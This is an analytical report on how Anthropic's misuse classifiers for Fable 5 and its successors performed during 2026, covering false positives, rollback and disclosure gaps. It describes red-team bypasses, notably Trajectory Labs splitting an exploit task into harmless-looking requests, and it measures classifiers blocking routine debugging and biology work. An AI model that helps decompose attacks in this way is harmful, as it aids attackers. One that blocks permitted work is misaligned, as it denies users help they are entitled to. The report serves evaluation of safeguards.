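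The zero for computer security is weak evidence that the classifier was well calibrated, because the test used textbook questions and, as the next month showed, the classifier's false positives occur mostly in real coding work.

### The suspension and the July classifier

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

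Anthropic then tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. On that evidence, the bypass gave attackers nothing new and would rate level 0 on the severity scale Anthropic drafted in July. But Anthropic did the testing and wrote the scale itself, and it had no agreed standard to cite when the government acted.

Outside researchers found the bypass, as a reporting programme is meant to allow. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage after a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed a separate jailbreak, and told SecurityWeek that it had found no evidence of anyone getting truly dangerous content past the safeguards. The article doesn't give the number of conversations reviewed or the chance that the review would have caught a real jailbreak, so the result is only modest evidence that no such content got through.

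The suspension is weak evidence about Anthropic's rollback rules, because a legal order forced it. But it did reveal that Anthropic had no way to restrict the model for some users and keep it running for the rest. As a result, everyone lost access for almost three weeks.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for new techniques. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

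Anthropic said that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. The example service has 2 million debugging exchanges a day, so flagging one more in every 1,000 would add 2,000 false positives a day, about 40% more than the whole service normally has.

Many users thought the model itself had become worse. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking firm showed within a day that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. This is one commentator's account, but it fits users' tendency to blame the model for a fallback answer.

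Unlike the biology blocks, the extra blocks on debugging were errors by Anthropic's own standard, because the company counts debugging as benign use. Anthropic had foreseen these errors and accepted them in order to make the repair. Outsiders can't tell whether the classifier was also miscalibrated, because that depends on how many errors Anthropic had accepted, and the company has not published a limit.

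### Looser biology rules in August

On 7 August, Anthropic announced the looser biology rules and the retrained classifier. Together they had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Anthropic had consulted internal and external experts on the new rules. Users could now get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, while requests about professional research still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

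Anthropic didn't need an alarm to find this problem because it had created the problem on purpose. The difficult part was loosening the safeguard without letting dangerous requests through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but "generally" could mean a miss rate of 1% or 10%.

The 85% also combines two changes. Some requests got through because the rules now allowed them, and others because the classifier applied the rules better. Only the second change is an improvement in accuracy. Anthropic could have separated the two by asking reviewers to judge a sample of the old classifier's flags under both the old and the new rules. Flags that were right under the old rules and wrong under the new ones would show the effect of the policy change.

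The new classifier reached Anthropic's own apps and platform on 6 August and was due to reach Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds later, so two versions were live at once for a while. A sudden rise in flags on one side would have been visible, although this wasn't a proper canary release because cloud customers do different work from app users.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Its *System Card* (2026) contains the most useful public evidence on false positives in this case. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had, though more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

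This is a version of benign-traffic sampling, so it is much better evidence than a count of complaints. It has two weaknesses. People may bring harder security work to Fable than to Opus, and the description of the test omits how often the language model's choices agreed with human judgement.

The system card also describes a wider safety margin because of Fable 5.1's greater hacking ability, but in the same passage reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because the card defines false positives as blocks of uses that the classifier isn't intended to block, which excludes blocks within the safety margin. In June and August, Anthropic had used the term for harmless requests blocked within that margin. Anyone comparing the documents could therefore mistake a change of definition for an improvement. The test on defensive traffic avoids this problem because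 it counts every block.

The rules also changed again with Fable 5.1, which is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often work from. Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic's estimate that Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Some of that drop must come from the looser rule, and interventions include correct blocks.

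Anthropic also published benchmark scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side. As paddo points out, Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line. According to a footnote, the gap came from cybersecurity safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The two versions are the same model, so the comparison isolates the safeguards' effect on performance well. The classifiers probably interrupted more than one task in 20, because the fallback model would have solved some of the tasks it received.

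The classifiers caught essentially every harmful example in Anthropic's own test set. Outside testers had little success getting past them. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan got useful answers to none of 100 harmful questions and 2 of 100 dual-use ones. By the rule of three, zero successes on the harmful questions is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3% on similar questions.

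Another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and found a weakness that counting exchanges would not reveal. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into requests that looked defensive or educational, and never told Fable 5.1 the overall goal. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, and in each of the four a weaker model supplied critical steps. Anthropic's policy allows every request that Fable 5.1 answered.

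Fable 5.2 launched on 9 November and kept strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs security and biomedical organisations to Mythos through recently expanded verification programmes. This helps professionals who can prove who they are, but not students or hobbyists whose harmless requests look similar.

### Which figures are public

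Anthropic's announcements gave outsiders enough to see the direction of most changes, but seldom the size of the remaining errors.

| Measure | Main public evidence | Missing from these announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks overall | Under 5% of sessions at launch | Rate per exchange, and the share that was harmless |
| False positives by segment | Tests on defensive security traffic, and a list of the categories with the lowest rates | Live rates for clinical questions, school biology or debugging |
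| Misses | Results from attack tests | An estimate for live traffic |
| Rollback rules | A promise to act at once on the most severe jailbreaks | The amount of overblocking that would trigger a reversal |

The list in the second row covers biology, distillation and frontier AI development, so cybersecurity probably had the highest false positive rate in September. Anthropic has some reason to keep an estimate of misses private, since it could show attackers where to focus. That reason hardly applies to false positives, because an anonymous tester could estimate their rate by subject with 120 questions, and attackers can do the same.

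### Was the strictness justified?

Anthropic's main defence is that beneficial biology is hard to distinguish from harmful biology. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril was developed from research on snake venom. A state weapons programme could describe its work in the same terms. Anthropic found in tests that Fable 5 could give such a programme significant help, and the harm might be catastrophic, whereas a student whose question was blocked still got an answer from a capable fallback model.

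Anthropic also argues that strict safeguards let everyone else have the model sooner. The dates support this, since the better biology classifier was ready about two months after launch, and waiting for it would have delayed access for programmers and office workers too. Anthropic said publicly on the first day that the classifiers were too strict.

Critics can reply that the burden of this early release fell on a small group. A biologist who subscribed to Fable 5 in June got answers from Opus 4.8 to most professional questions, and the published average did not show how much access such users lost. Anthropic could have started much of the August work (rewriting rules, consulting experts and retraining) before launch by running the classifier in shadow mode on biology questions sent to Opus. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too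 trigger-happy for launch", though he praised the model.

The July change is harder to defend on safety grounds alone. According to Anthropic, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, yet the repair interrupted harmless debugging. Anthropic developed the repair with the government while the export controls were still in force, so a stricter classifier may have been necessary to make the model available again.

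On balance, the defence is strong for biology at launch, where Anthropic chose the strictness, explained it and later reduced it. It is weaker for routine coding, where the classifiers blocked work they were not meant to block and Anthropic set no public limit on how many such errors it would accept.

### The pause in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed that the company had recently chosen differently, pausing the general release of new frontier models and pushing back some launches until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The disclosure appeared in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower development of frontier AI. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage, which says Anthropic had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that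 more capable models require. This pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model.

In June, Anthropic dealt with imperfect classifiers by widening the safety margin and releasing the model anyway. That approach might no longer work, for at least two reasons. A wider margin catches more requests that look slightly dangerous, but does little against a jailbreak that makes a dangerous request look ordinary. The margin needed for a stronger model might also block so much harmless work that few people would want to use the model. Amodei didn't specify in the statement which kind of error was the problem, and the two need different fixes.

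The company found this problem itself before the models reached the public, which is the safest time to find it. It also accepted a commercial cost of uncertain size. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the day's news and that the announcement came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community.

The pause has no published end date. It will end when the classifiers meet Anthropic's standard, but the statement doesn't specify the miss rate or false positive rate required. If Anthropic releases a new model in the spring, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the classifiers improved or the standard changed unless the company publishes both the standard and the results.
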